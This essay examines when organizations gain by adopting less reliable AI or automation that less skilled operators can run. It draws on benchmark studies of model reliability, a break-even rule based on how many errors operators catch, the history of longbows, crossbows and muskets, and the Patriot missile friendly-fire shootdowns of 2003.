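# Adopting Less Reliable AI Because It Needs Less Skilled Operators

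## The trade between reliability and operator skill

An organization can often give a task either to a specialist, who has trained for years and is usually scarce, or to an ordinary employee using a tool that may take only a short course to learn. The choice is easy when the tool is also more accurate. It is harder when the tool makes more mistakes than the specialist would, but the organization still wants it because almost anyone on staff can run it. Armies, airlines, benefit offices, clinics and software firms have all faced some version of this choice, a few of them long before computers.

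A tool's operator skill requirement is the training and experience a person needs before an employer lets them run it. Lowering the requirement saves wages and training time, but it can also remove the only person who would have recognized a bad answer, because recognizing a mistake in a task takes largely the same knowledge as doing the task. The question of when an organization gains by choosing the less reliable tool is therefore tied to how that choice affects, over the years, people's ability to notice and correct the tool's errors.

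### Less reliable than whom

Arguments about automation often switch between three comparisons. The first is with the expert baseline, which is a trained specialist's performance on the same task. The second is with the worker the tool actually replaces, who may be a generalist, a trainee or an overworked clerk. The third is with no service at all, which is the real alternative for a patient who lives a day's travel from the nearest specialist. A tool can perform worse than the specialist and still be better than both the clerk and no service.

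Results for a Microsoft diagnostic system show how easily a comparison with experts can be confused with a comparison with the person the system would replace. The system simulates a panel of clinicians working through a case step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The result passed peer review but came from controlled simulations, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Generalists would refer many complex cases to specialists, so the result does not show how the system compares with the expert baseline. It compares the system with the person it would replace only in clinics where general physicians currently diagnose these cases.

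AI now matches or beats trained specialists on many tasks, so anyone who calls a tool less reliable than an expert has to show it for the task at hand. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) compares models with experts on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a person and one by a model. As early as December 2025, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discussed a 70.9% win rate against professionals. Such figures need some care, because the public leaderboard reports wins both with and without ties, and a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing work was.

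The sharpest dispute is in medicine. In a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla review hundreds of studies and argue that AI already outperforms physicians on five basic tasks, including drawing useful information out of patients, diagnosing them and managing chronic disease (reported in IT之家, *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026). They also expect AI working alone to do better than a physician working with it. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradict the paper's conclusion. He pointed to a February 2026 *Nature* article in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot.

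The *Nature* finding is directly relevant to low-skill operation. A person may fail to get the right answer from a model that can produce it, perhaps because they leave out a symptom or do not know what to ask. The error rate that matters to an adopter is therefore that of the tool and its operator together, which researchers cannot measure by giving the tool clean case notes.

### More than an average

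Reliability here means how often a tool or person gets the task right, including on unusual cases and repeated tries. Average accuracy can look excellent even when reliability is mediocre.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the gap between accuracy on a single try and reliability over repeated tries. It used 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family of four questions has an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout but keep the same logic. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The paper used the same answers to estimate how often a model would be right every time if it tried each question in a family four times, for sixteen tries in all.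 For those five models, this estimate averaged 85.8%.

Some of that drop comes simply from requiring every try to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries. If the tries were independent, it would succeed sixteen times in a row about 70% of the time. It managed 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. An employer can learn about the consistent failures and warn operators, but the intermittent ones are harder to warn about.

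Individual human raters, working without calculators or web search, answered 90.8% of the original exam questions correctly, which is lower than the best models scored on a single try. But the raters got one attempt each and never saw the variants, so their consistency is unknown. While writing the exam, Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so it is useful for finding weak spots but a poor guide to error rates in everyday use.

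Many of the models' mistakes on the exam were of a kind that an operator could easily miss. In 40% of failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element (a second AI judge put the share at 32%). The models also rarely expressed doubt when they were wrong. OpenAI's models hedged in 7% of their failures and Google's in 14%, though Anthropic's did so in 39%. But the models were weakest at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which the human raters found among the easiest tasks. An operator with no special training may therefore be well placed to catch some errors, provided they look at the picture themselves.

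Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether the tool behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works when the wording or the conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety, in their narrow sense, is a limit on how bad a failure gets. To measure consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. A task the tool always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0.

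The measure distinguishes between tools with the same average accuracy. Suppose two tools are both 90% accurate. The first fails the same tenth of the tasks every time, and scores 1. The second has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt, and scores 0.64. An organization can give its novices a list of the tasks the first tool fails and tell them to send those to a specialist, but it can't write such a list for the second tool, because that tool could fail on any task.

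Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability. The gains were moderate on simulated customer service and barely visible on general assistant tasks. Newer models may have improved faster. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the sixteen-try score of Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, although answering short questions is simpler than acting as an agent.

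Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a heavy tail in the failures of AI agents, with most benign and a few catastrophic. An error count weights both equally. Whether an error rate is tolerable can also depend on whether anyone checks the output. For Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, since a person reviews an assistant's work before it takes effect. The value of that review depends on how many errors the person notices.

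### When the tool pays

The catch rate is the share of a tool's errors that its operator notices and corrects before they do harm. With it, the choice between tool and expert comes down to a short sum. A case handled by the expert costs the expert's fee plus the expert's error rate times the harm that an error does. A case handled by the tool costs the tool and its operator, plus the harm from whatever errors the operator fails to catch. The tool is the cheaper arrangement when:

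**saving per case > harm per error × [tool error rate × (1 − catch rate) − expert error rate]**

The bracket is the number of extra errors per case that get through. Dividing the saving by the bracket gives the break-even harm, the cost per error at which the extra errors cancel the saving. If the bracket is zero or negative, the tool lets through no more errors than the expert, so any saving justifies it.

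An invented example shows how much depends on the catch rate. Suppose an expert costs 60 per case and errs 5% of the time, while a novice and the tool together cost 15 and err 10% of the time. The tool saves 45 per case.

| Catch rate | Uncaught errors per 100 cases | Extra errors compared with the expert | Break-even harm | Result per case if an error costs 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 900 | loses 30 |
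| 20% | 8 | 3 | 1,500 | breaks even |
| 30% | 7 | 2 | 2,250 | gains 15 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | no limit | gains 45 |

If an error costs an organization 1,500 and its first operators catch 30% of the tool's mistakes, adopting the tool saves money. If those operators then leave, or stop looking closely, and the catch rate drops to zero, the organization loses 30 per case with the same tool at the same price. Catching 30% of the errors was worth 45 per case, as much as the organization saved by doing without the expert.

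The result also depends on who bears the harm from mistakes. Suppose the organization bears only a tenth of it, and customers, patients or bystanders bear the rest. With a catch rate of zero, the organization's own break-even harm rises from 900 to 9,000. At a harm of 1,500, it gains 37.50 per case while other people lose 67.50, so its accounts show a gain even though the tool causes a net loss overall. The organization then has little financial reason to measure its catch rate.

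The conclusion can reverse when the tool is compared with something other than the expert. If it replaces a hurried generalist who costs 30 and errs 12% of the time, it is both cheaper and more accurate, so it is worth using at any level of harm. If there was no service before, and 20% of the people concerned came to harm as a result, the tool costs 15 more than doing nothing but halves the number of bad outcomes. It is then worth using whenever a bad outcome costs more than 150. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for the tool when the alternative is no service, although they weaken it when the alternative is a more reliable expert.

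The rule leaves out some things that can matter a good deal. It treats every error as equally harmful. If the tool's uncaught errors do twice as much harm as the expert's, the break-even harm of an expert's error drops from 900 to 300 at a catch rate of zero. The rule also has no separate term for operators who overrule the tool when it is right, so those mistakes have to be counted in the tool's error rate. Emanuel and Khosla's claim that a physician makes the AI's results worse implies that in some jobs such mistakes outnumber the good catches. Careful checking also takes time, which should be included in the tool's cost. The rule's most important omission is change over time, since several bodies of theory give reasons to expect its terms to shift after adoption.

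### Why the terms move

The catch rate has been studied the longest. In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine acts and a person watches and steps in when needed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and flight decks, asked whether an unskilled operator could do the watching, and she thought the job far more demanding than it looked. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Alarms can take over that part, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. In complex processes the operator also has to know what correct behavior looks like, which takes special training or displays. And when the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so taking over requires more skill than running the process normally.

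Bainbridge also noted that manual skill fades without use, and that a working knowledge of a process develops only when people use it and see the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats her central point more than forty years later, that people who supervise automation cannot really be unskilled.

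The machines in Bainbridge's paper do the job better than their operators, whereas the tools at issue here do it worse than an expert. That difference shrinks once an organization replaces the expert with a novice, because the tool may well be better than the person watching it, and that person has little basis for deciding which of its answers to reject. A less reliable tool might still be easier to supervise in one respect. Bainbridge noted that operators stop monitoring a system that has run acceptably for a long time, and that frequent alarms give them practice, so a tool that errs once in ten cases may keep its operator more alert than one that errs once in ten thousand. That is a guess from her argument, and experiments on people reading mammograms with AI help are a better guide to how often people actually catch errors.

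Even skilled operators can miss a system's errors because of automation complacency or automation bias. Automation complacency is poor monitoring by operators who assume the system is working and so don't look at the evidence. Automation bias is following the system's output, or failing to act without its prompt, despite contrary evidence that may be in plain view. Making operators look again therefore helps only if they are willing to believe what they see.

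The word deskilling covers both a person losing a skill they once had, as in Bainbridge's control rooms, and an employer redesigning a job so that it no longer needs the skill. Harry Braverman wrote about the second kind in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), arguing that managers under capitalism separate the planning of work from its execution so that they can hire cheaper workers for the execution and keep control of the whole. On this view, employers often buy a machine because it needs less skilled operators, since workers who are easy to replace have less bargaining power. The book set off a long debate about what skill is and who controls it. The adoption rule has no term for bargaining power, so if Braverman was right, some employers will adopt a tool even when it fails the rule.

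Newcomers face a separate problem called never-skilling, in which they fail to acquire a skill because a tool does the work they would have learned from. Researchers have looked for these losses in colonoscopy and programming, and either kind would lower the catch rate. Either could also make the tool look better by comparison. If practicing experts get worse, the bracket in the rule shrinks. If they become scarce, their fees rise and the saving grows. An organization could therefore find the tool more attractive each year even if its accuracy hasn't improved, and find it steadily harder to go back.

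The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo focus on the size of the saving. Automation displaces workers from particular tasks, but when it cuts costs substantially, the economy can expand and demand for labor can rise in the tasks that remain. A so-so technology displaces workers while raising productivity only slightly, so it creates little new demand for labor to offset the loss. In an article from MIT Sloan, Acemoglu gives the example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later admitted was a mistake. Uncaught errors can turn a tool into a so-so technology without anyone noticing. In the invented example, with a catch rate of 30% and a harm of 1,500, the saving of 45 shrinks to a real gain of 15, but a firm that bears a tenth of the harm would still record a gain of 42.

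The best-developed account of whether an organization can adopt a tool at all comes from the study of armed forces. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that an innovation spreads according to what it demands of its adopters, measured by financial intensity and organizational capital. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) explains that financial intensity covers the unit cost of the hardware and whether the technology has commercial uses or only military ones. Organizational capital covers how far the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task, and whose status it threatens. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used it mainly to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned it into a floating airfield.

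A tool that needs less training requires less of the organization, so it should spread to more users, including armies that could never have trained the specialists. This is an inference from Horowitz's theory, which he does not present as a theory of operator skill. The inference has some support in his article, where he writes that a military's ability to employ a technology depends partly on how difficult it is to use, and that rich countries with small populations are keen to substitute capital for labor.

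The same theory also gives reasons for doubt. A tool that makes an elite skill unnecessary threatens the people who have that skill, and they often run the organization. Horowitz notes that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, has been slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft. He also expects militaries that adopt AI to need new specialists, including people who can test whether the systems are reliable. An army that cuts operator training may therefore have to train testers.

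## Longbows, crossbows and muskets

The musket is the best-known example given of a worse tool winning because it was easier to use, but two historians of the period's armies, David Eltis and Lindsay Boynton, reject this account, and the English evidence largely supports them. On the familiar account, a good sixteenth-century archer could outshoot any musketeer but needed years of practice, while a peasant could learn the musket in a few hours, so armies gave up the better weapon for one that almost anyone could fire. The earlier choice between the longbow and the crossbow may be a better example of rulers preferring an inferior weapon, although the economists who proposed it think those rulers were afraid of their own subjects rather than short of money.

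### Were musketeers quick to train?

The idea seems to go back to Michael Roberts, who argued in the 1950s that a military revolution transformed warfare in the seventeenth century. According to Eltis, Roberts held that the bow was superior to sixteenth-century firearms and that firearms made training simpler and cheaper. *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers*, a post on the blog Bow vs. Musket by someone who shoots both weapons, quotes Eltis and many writers of the time.

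The familiar account is partly right. Drawing a heavy war bow takes strength that people need years to build. Hugh Latimer, a sixteenth-century bishop, recalled getting bigger bows as he grew, and thought that nobody shot well without being brought up to it. A musket needs much less strength and is easier to aim, because the ball flies fairly straight for the first 50 to 80 yards. Even the blogger, who thinks Roberts was wrong and has shot many thousands of arrows, is more accurate with a musket.

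But a musketeer had to do more than aim. Most firearms of the period were matchlocks, which a soldier fired with a smoldering cord. He had to keep the cord, which was lit at both ends, away from loose gunpowder while he loaded, with other men doing the same a few feet away. Robert Barret, an English military writer, warned in 1598 that unskilled men with firearms might hurt themselves more than the enemy. Accidents also happened outside the army, often enough that *Firearms accidents in sixteenth-century England* (Gunn and Gromelski, 2023) could use coroners' inquests to study the hazards of different firing mechanisms. A musketeer also had to keep his place in a large formation, and often to advance with his row, fire and march back in order while the next row came forward. Jacob de Gheyn's drill book of 1607 used 117 drawings to teach soldiers how to handle pikes, muskets and calivers,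 which were lighter than muskets.

Eltis concludes that musketeers needed considerable training, and that even writers who doubted the value of firearms thought the weapons required experienced users. Boynton, in *The Elizabethan Militia* (1967), calls the argument from shorter training "specious". He points out that English governments had once assumed that levies could learn what they needed on the way to a battle, but that the Elizabethan trained bands were based on the idea that every soldier needed a minimum of instruction. The Privy Council's orders fit his view. In 1584 the Council cut the number of men that the coastal counties had to train, but told the counties to give priority to training "the shot", the men with firearms.

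Contrary to the familiar account, English commanders sometimes gave bows to untrained men. Barret thought the bow obsolete but wanted to keep the existing stock for men without training, since most of them could already handle one. A Captain Yorke, writing from the siege of Rouen in 1593, suggested arming the laborers digging the trenches with pikes and bows, because these were "natural weapons" that needed no teaching.

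English archers needed no teaching partly because they had already taught themselves. The law required men to practice archery, and the state could fine those who didn't. John Smythe, who wrote in defense of the bow, noted that the country's archers had become excellent at no public expense. Training musketeers was more expensive because the government had to pay for the soldiers' time, an instructor and powder. A 1567 plan to train 4,000 men with the arquebus, an early firearm, would have cost £16,656 a year. That is a little over £4 a man, or about 125 days' pay at the ordinary wage of eight pence a day. The government dropped the plan, and the cost of training delayed the adoption of firearms for years. Archery took training too, but men practiced in their own time on Sundays and holidays, which the Crown's accounts didn't include.

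The government accepted the expense because it wanted what firearms could do. Even Smythe conceded that they were better for skirmishes, ambushes, night attacks and fighting in trenches. The government had not run out of archers either. The archery law stayed in force until 1631. In 1627 Charles I, who was nostalgic for the bow, asked for a quarter of an expedition to carry bows, and officials found at least some archers at very short notice.

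Evidence from France also weakens the familiar account. In October 1474, officials in the walled town of Troyes went from house to house listing weapons. Contamine's *L'armement des populations urbaines dans la France* gives the totals as 547 handguns, 287 crossbows and 37 bows. He attributes the shortage of bows to Troyes being in a large region where the crossbow was the normal missile weapon. Crossbows are easy to learn, so if handguns were displacing anything in such towns, it was another low-skill weapon, and needing less training can hardly have been their main attraction. The inventory covers household weapons rather than what armies carried, but it suggests that England, with its many archers, is an unusual place from which to explain the rise of the gun.

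The English sources show fairly clearly that the government did not adopt firearms to save money on training, because it knew that firearms would cost it more. The blogger also read every published sixteenth-century English comparison of bows and firearms he could find, and no writer on either side listed quick or cheap training among the advantages of firearms. Advocates of firearms would have had good reason to make that argument if they believed it.

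No one yet knows how long a complete beginner would have needed to learn each weapon. Humfrey Barwick, who favored firearms, thought that a pikeman would be better trained in six days than a musketeer in sixty, but the blogger knows of no such comparison between musketeers and archers. One of his readers reports that Barwick also claimed to have matched the best archers in England after a few months with an arquebus. That is at least close to the argument, supposedly never made at the time, that firearms took less training than bows. A country with no tradition of archery might well have trained musketeers faster than archers. The blogger suggests looking in Chinese sources from the Ming and Qing dynasties, since Qing armies seem to have trained both archers and musketeers formally.

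### Why France and Scotland kept the crossbow

Between 1332 and 1428, English armies with longbows repeatedly beat larger Scottish and French forces. At Halidon Hill in 1333, about 8,000 English soldiers faced some 15,000 Scots, who lost thousands of men while the English lost 14. These figures come from Allen and Leeson (2015), who ask in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* why France and Scotland didn't adopt the longbow. Both kept relying on the crossbow, which Allen and Leeson consider inferior. Its main weakness was that it took much longer to reload. English archers could shoot up to about ten arrows a minute, according to the Musée de l'Armée's *Birth of the modern state and development of artillery*.

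Almost anyone could learn to use a crossbow, while a longbowman took years to train. Ease of use is therefore the obvious explanation, but Allen and Leeson draw a political conclusion from the same difference. A longbow was cheap and easy to make, so a ruler could not control who owned one. It was also of little military use unless he had large numbers of his subjects trained to shoot it. According to TheCollector's *Why Were There Archery Contests in Medieval England?*, Edward III of England made men practice on Sundays and holidays, and in 1363 he banned other sports on those days. A king who did this filled his country with skilled archers who could easily afford longbows, and a noble who wanted the throne could recruit them.

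The crossbow avoided this danger because it was harder to make and its users needed no national program of practice. Each ruler therefore had to weigh safety from foreign enemies against safety from his own nobles. Allen and Leeson argue that only England was politically stable enough for its kings to choose the longbow, which was the better weapon, and that the rulers of France and Scotland accepted the crossbow because they were more afraid of rebellion.

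Two kings facing the same enemy could sensibly choose different weapons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the longbow cuts a king's risk of losing his throne to a foreign army from 20% to 10%. In a stable kingdom it raises the risk of a successful revolt from 2% to 5%, so the king is about 7 percentage points safer with it. In an unstable kingdom it raises the risk of a successful revolt from 15% to 30%, so the king is about 5 points less safe. The unstable king's subjects might still prefer the longbow, because they suffer in an invasion and may not much mind which noble family rules them.

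At least one French source describes this fear directly. The chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins, whom Contamine quotes, wrote that in 1394 the French government banned all games except shooting with the bow or crossbow. Frenchmen soon shot better than the English, and the authorities became afraid, because archers who banded together would have been stronger than the princes and nobles. The government then limited how many archers each town and district could have. Christine de Pizan, writing in 1412–13, thought a prince could do nothing more foolish than let the common people arm themselves. She advised a prince with too few nobles and men-at-arms to hire foreign soldiers, as rulers did in Italy. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2021) describes how Italian city-states replaced their citizen armies with mercenaries they knew to be treacherous.

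The 1394 episode fits the theory imperfectly, though. The government had encouraged both weapons and then limited both archers and crossbowmen. It seems to have feared trained shooters in general, but Allen and Leeson's theory requires it to have feared the longbow in particular.

### Objections to the political explanation

Contamine's wider conclusion fits poorly with Allen and Leeson's theory, though he was not writing about it. He firmly rejects the idea that French rulers systematically tried to disarm their subjects. Kings relied on towns to provide their own defence and generally encouraged them to buy weapons. In 1467 Louis XI ordered the people of Paris to equip themselves for war, and that September he reviewed at least 28,000 of them outside the walls. However, Contamine does not cover the countryside, and most of his examples come from decades after the English victories that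 Allen and Leeson try to explain.

France did eventually raise archers from its villages, which is harder for the theory to explain. Charles VII's ordinance of April 1448, the subject of TIFAM's *One Bowman from Every Parish* (2026), called for a bowman from every parish. These *francs-archers* at first carried bows and swords, according to Spencer's *Change and Continuity in English Armies, 1453–1513* (2025). Louis XI disbanded them because of his army's defeat abroad, at the Battle of Guinegate in 1479, and not because of a revolt at home. Allen and Leeson could reply that Charles was more secure by 1448 than earlier French kings had been, and that one man per parish is a small force that is easy to count. Both replies are reasonable, but they show how easily the theory can accommodate contrary evidence if nobody measures stability separately from the choice of weapon.

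The same problem affects England. When the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the theory's abstract in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016), a reader replied with a list of English upheavals that included the barons' revolt against Edward II, the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, Henry IV's seizure of the throne and the Wars of the Roses. The reader was not writing as a historian, but the events are well known, and most fall within or close to the longbow's great period. Spencer adds that bows were among the main weapons English forces bought early in the Wars of the Roses. English nobles therefore did fight one another with archers. This supports Allen and Leeson's claim that a trained population was useful to rebels, but makes it harder to believe that English kings were safe from the danger.

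Other historians doubt that the longbow was so superior. EBSCO's article on the Battle of Crécy calls it an exaggeration to say that the weapon caused a military revolution. At Halidon Hill, the archers did not inflict all the losses, because the Scots were also attacking uphill and mounted knights hunted them down as they fled. The crossbow's slow rate of shooting probably mattered less behind a town wall, where it was often used in France. If the longbow's advantage was smaller than claimed, there is less for a political theory to explain.

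Rulers may also have had less choice than the theory assumes. Steven Gunn, whom Spencer quotes, finds that authorities all over Europe struggled to get their subjects to take up the weapons chosen for them. English armies may have kept the bow into the sixteenth century mainly because they kept winning with it, as several historians Spencer cites argue. France had no such run of victories with the bow.

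### Who holds the skill

If Allen and Leeson are even partly right, a ruler may choose a low-skill tool because he doesn't want many people to have the skill that the better tool requires. A calculation of costs and errors would leave out this motive. Harry Braverman suspected something similar of factory managers, but a manager who replaces craftsmen with a machine usually gains both lower wages and more control, so it is hard to tell which he wanted. A king who rejected the longbow, the cheaper weapon, got worse performance and didn't save on equipment, which makes control a more plausible motive on its own.

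The motive makes sense only if the ruler can control the tool. In 1382, rebels in Paris seized thousands of lead mallets stored for use against the English. After the revolt, Charles VI ordered the city's people to hand in their arms and armor, except their swords. He could not have confiscated a skill in the same way. But if a low-skill weapon is easy to obtain, it may be more dangerous to a ruler than one that is hard to learn, because a rebel can train an army in days. Pope Innocent II condemned the crossbow in 1139, though commanders ignored the ban. The popular historian William E. Welsh writes that the pope did so because the weapon threatened knights, nobles and kings, and notes that a peasant could learn to use it rather quickly.

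The musket spread even though it required more money and organization from the state, both of which Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory treats as obstacles. Governments paid for it because they thought it was the better weapon, which is a reason not to assume that a tool that looks easier to use was adopted for its ease. The histories of the crossbow and musket provide little evidence about whether unskilled operators can catch a tool's mistakes, because a crossbowman could usually see where his bolt had gone and a musketeer who handled his match carelessly knew immediately.

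## Patriot and Aegis: two ways to staff automated air defence

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its crew sees a target only as a symbol on a screen and relies on software to identify it. The software can run the interception of a ballistic missile in the few seconds available, which no specialist can do by hand, but it is much less dependable at telling a friendly aircraft from an enemy missile. The Army needed the software for interception, came to trust it with identification too, and then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews.

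John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the fullest account of how this happened. He has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. After Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, he led the Army's effort to improve their vigilance.

### Why automatic mode was brittle

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but a person has to approve each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, so the crew's job becomes supervisory control. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer ran the battle. This was reasonable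 because an object approaching at that altitude was very unlikely to be a friendly aircraft.

Patriot works much lower down, in airspace full of friendly traffic. Hawley calls its rules for engaging targets "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. For example, the software identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, by features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent. According to The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, these criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world. Broad criteria make the software less likely to miss a real missile but more likely to mistake an ordinary aircraft for one. In automatic mode, the crew also had few chances to influence an engagement, short of stopping it.

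Even a very low error rate is dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board thought that the roughly 60 Patriot units on the ground could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a target once in every million observations, it would make that mistake twice, yet no realistic number of test flights would reveal an error rate that low.

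### Success, trust and shorter training

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to run directly. Critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped, a question Hawley leaves aside, but the Army left the war very confident in the system. It did not act on anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, none of which had ended in a shootdown.

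In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on people and automation and warned the Army's system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode, but his warning had no effect. By 2002, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) found in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

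In the same period, according to Hawley, the Army's Patriot crews became less experienced and received less training, though he gives no figures. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that the developers had assumed automation would reduce training requirements. They therefore expected Patriot to need less skilled operators, though this was hardly the main reason for buying it. The Army's assignment practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Crews learned instead to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

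For *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco asked experts how long a newcomer took to qualify for a Patriot crew, and compared the answers with qualification times for two similar jobs.

| Job | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant (enlisted) | 9 months |
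| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | at least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28–40 months |

The American figures are the shortest likely times. They also overstate how much enlisted soldiers practised fighting an air battle, because more than half of their 19-week course dealt with maintenance. Hawley and colleagues cite research that people need at least about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become competent in a complex job. They don't claim that Israel's training was the right length, and they don't compare accident records. Their figures show that the US Army required far less preparation than organizations with similar jobs, but not how many more errors better-prepared operators would have caught.

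Crews could qualify without having faced a confusing situation. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that experts often described the entry-level certificate as a "learners permit". It showed that a crew could cope when things were as they appeared. The Army's board of inquiry later criticized Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment. Hawley argues that such training makes operators brittle in the same way as the software, so they are likely to fail in the situations where the software needs help.

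### The Tornado and the F-18

On March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which answers a coded radio query to show that the aircraft is friendly. *FlightGlobal* (2004) reported that the Tornado's device had failed, probably because of a power fault, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally. A Patriot battery on the ground was operating alone because vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf.

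The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, and Hawley says they had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. They fired, believing they were defending themselves, and both men in the Tornado died. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the operators had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and that investigators found no negligence.

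A person may well have approved the shot at the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified target. Hawley writes that the batteries in the later F-18 shootdown were in automatic mode, so if both accounts are right, the approved shot must have been the one at the Tornado. Requiring a person's approval would then have made no difference, because the person believed the software.

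After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted to check targets before firing any more missiles. They kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the software could select a target but not fire at it. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars then produced a false track, which the system reported as an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher fired as soon as it became ready.

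The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit. This Patriot model carries its own seeker, which switches on as the interceptor nears the target, and the seeker found a US Navy F-18 that happened to be in the area. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what the interceptor had hit.

The tactical director either did not know that his order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight, though Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. A better-trained director might have remembered what the standby arrangement did. But the arrangement was also a poor substitute for a proper consent step, since the director could give an order without meaning to authorize a launch and the launchers would still fire.

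### Two incidents or three

Published counts of these accidents differ because one includes an incident in which Patriot did not fire. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units in 2003, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. (In *Patriot Wars* he loosely describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements.) Kahn and colleagues list three friendly-fire incidents and three deaths. According to the Defense Science Board, the third incident was a US pilot firing on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Fox News adds that a Patriot system had been mistakenly tracking the fighter, and that the pilot bombed a radar in response. All three deaths came from the two incidents in which Patriot fired.

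The choice of denominator matters more. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one per 20,000 flights, which makes the system sound reliable, but two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is 18%, which makes it sound unreliable. A crew deciding whether to approve or abort a shot needs the 18% figure, because the software has already ruled out nearly all the friendly traffic by then. If crews had known beforehand that almost one target in five would be an ally, they would have had good reason to question their screens.

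### Whether better crews would have helped

Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that automation often raises the amount of training operators need, contrary to what its buyers expect. His reasons are largely the ones Bainbridge gave for process plants. He adds that an automated system is usually more complex than the one it replaces, with more indicators to watch, and that ordinary simulator sessions don't prepare operators for the extreme situations in which they are most needed.

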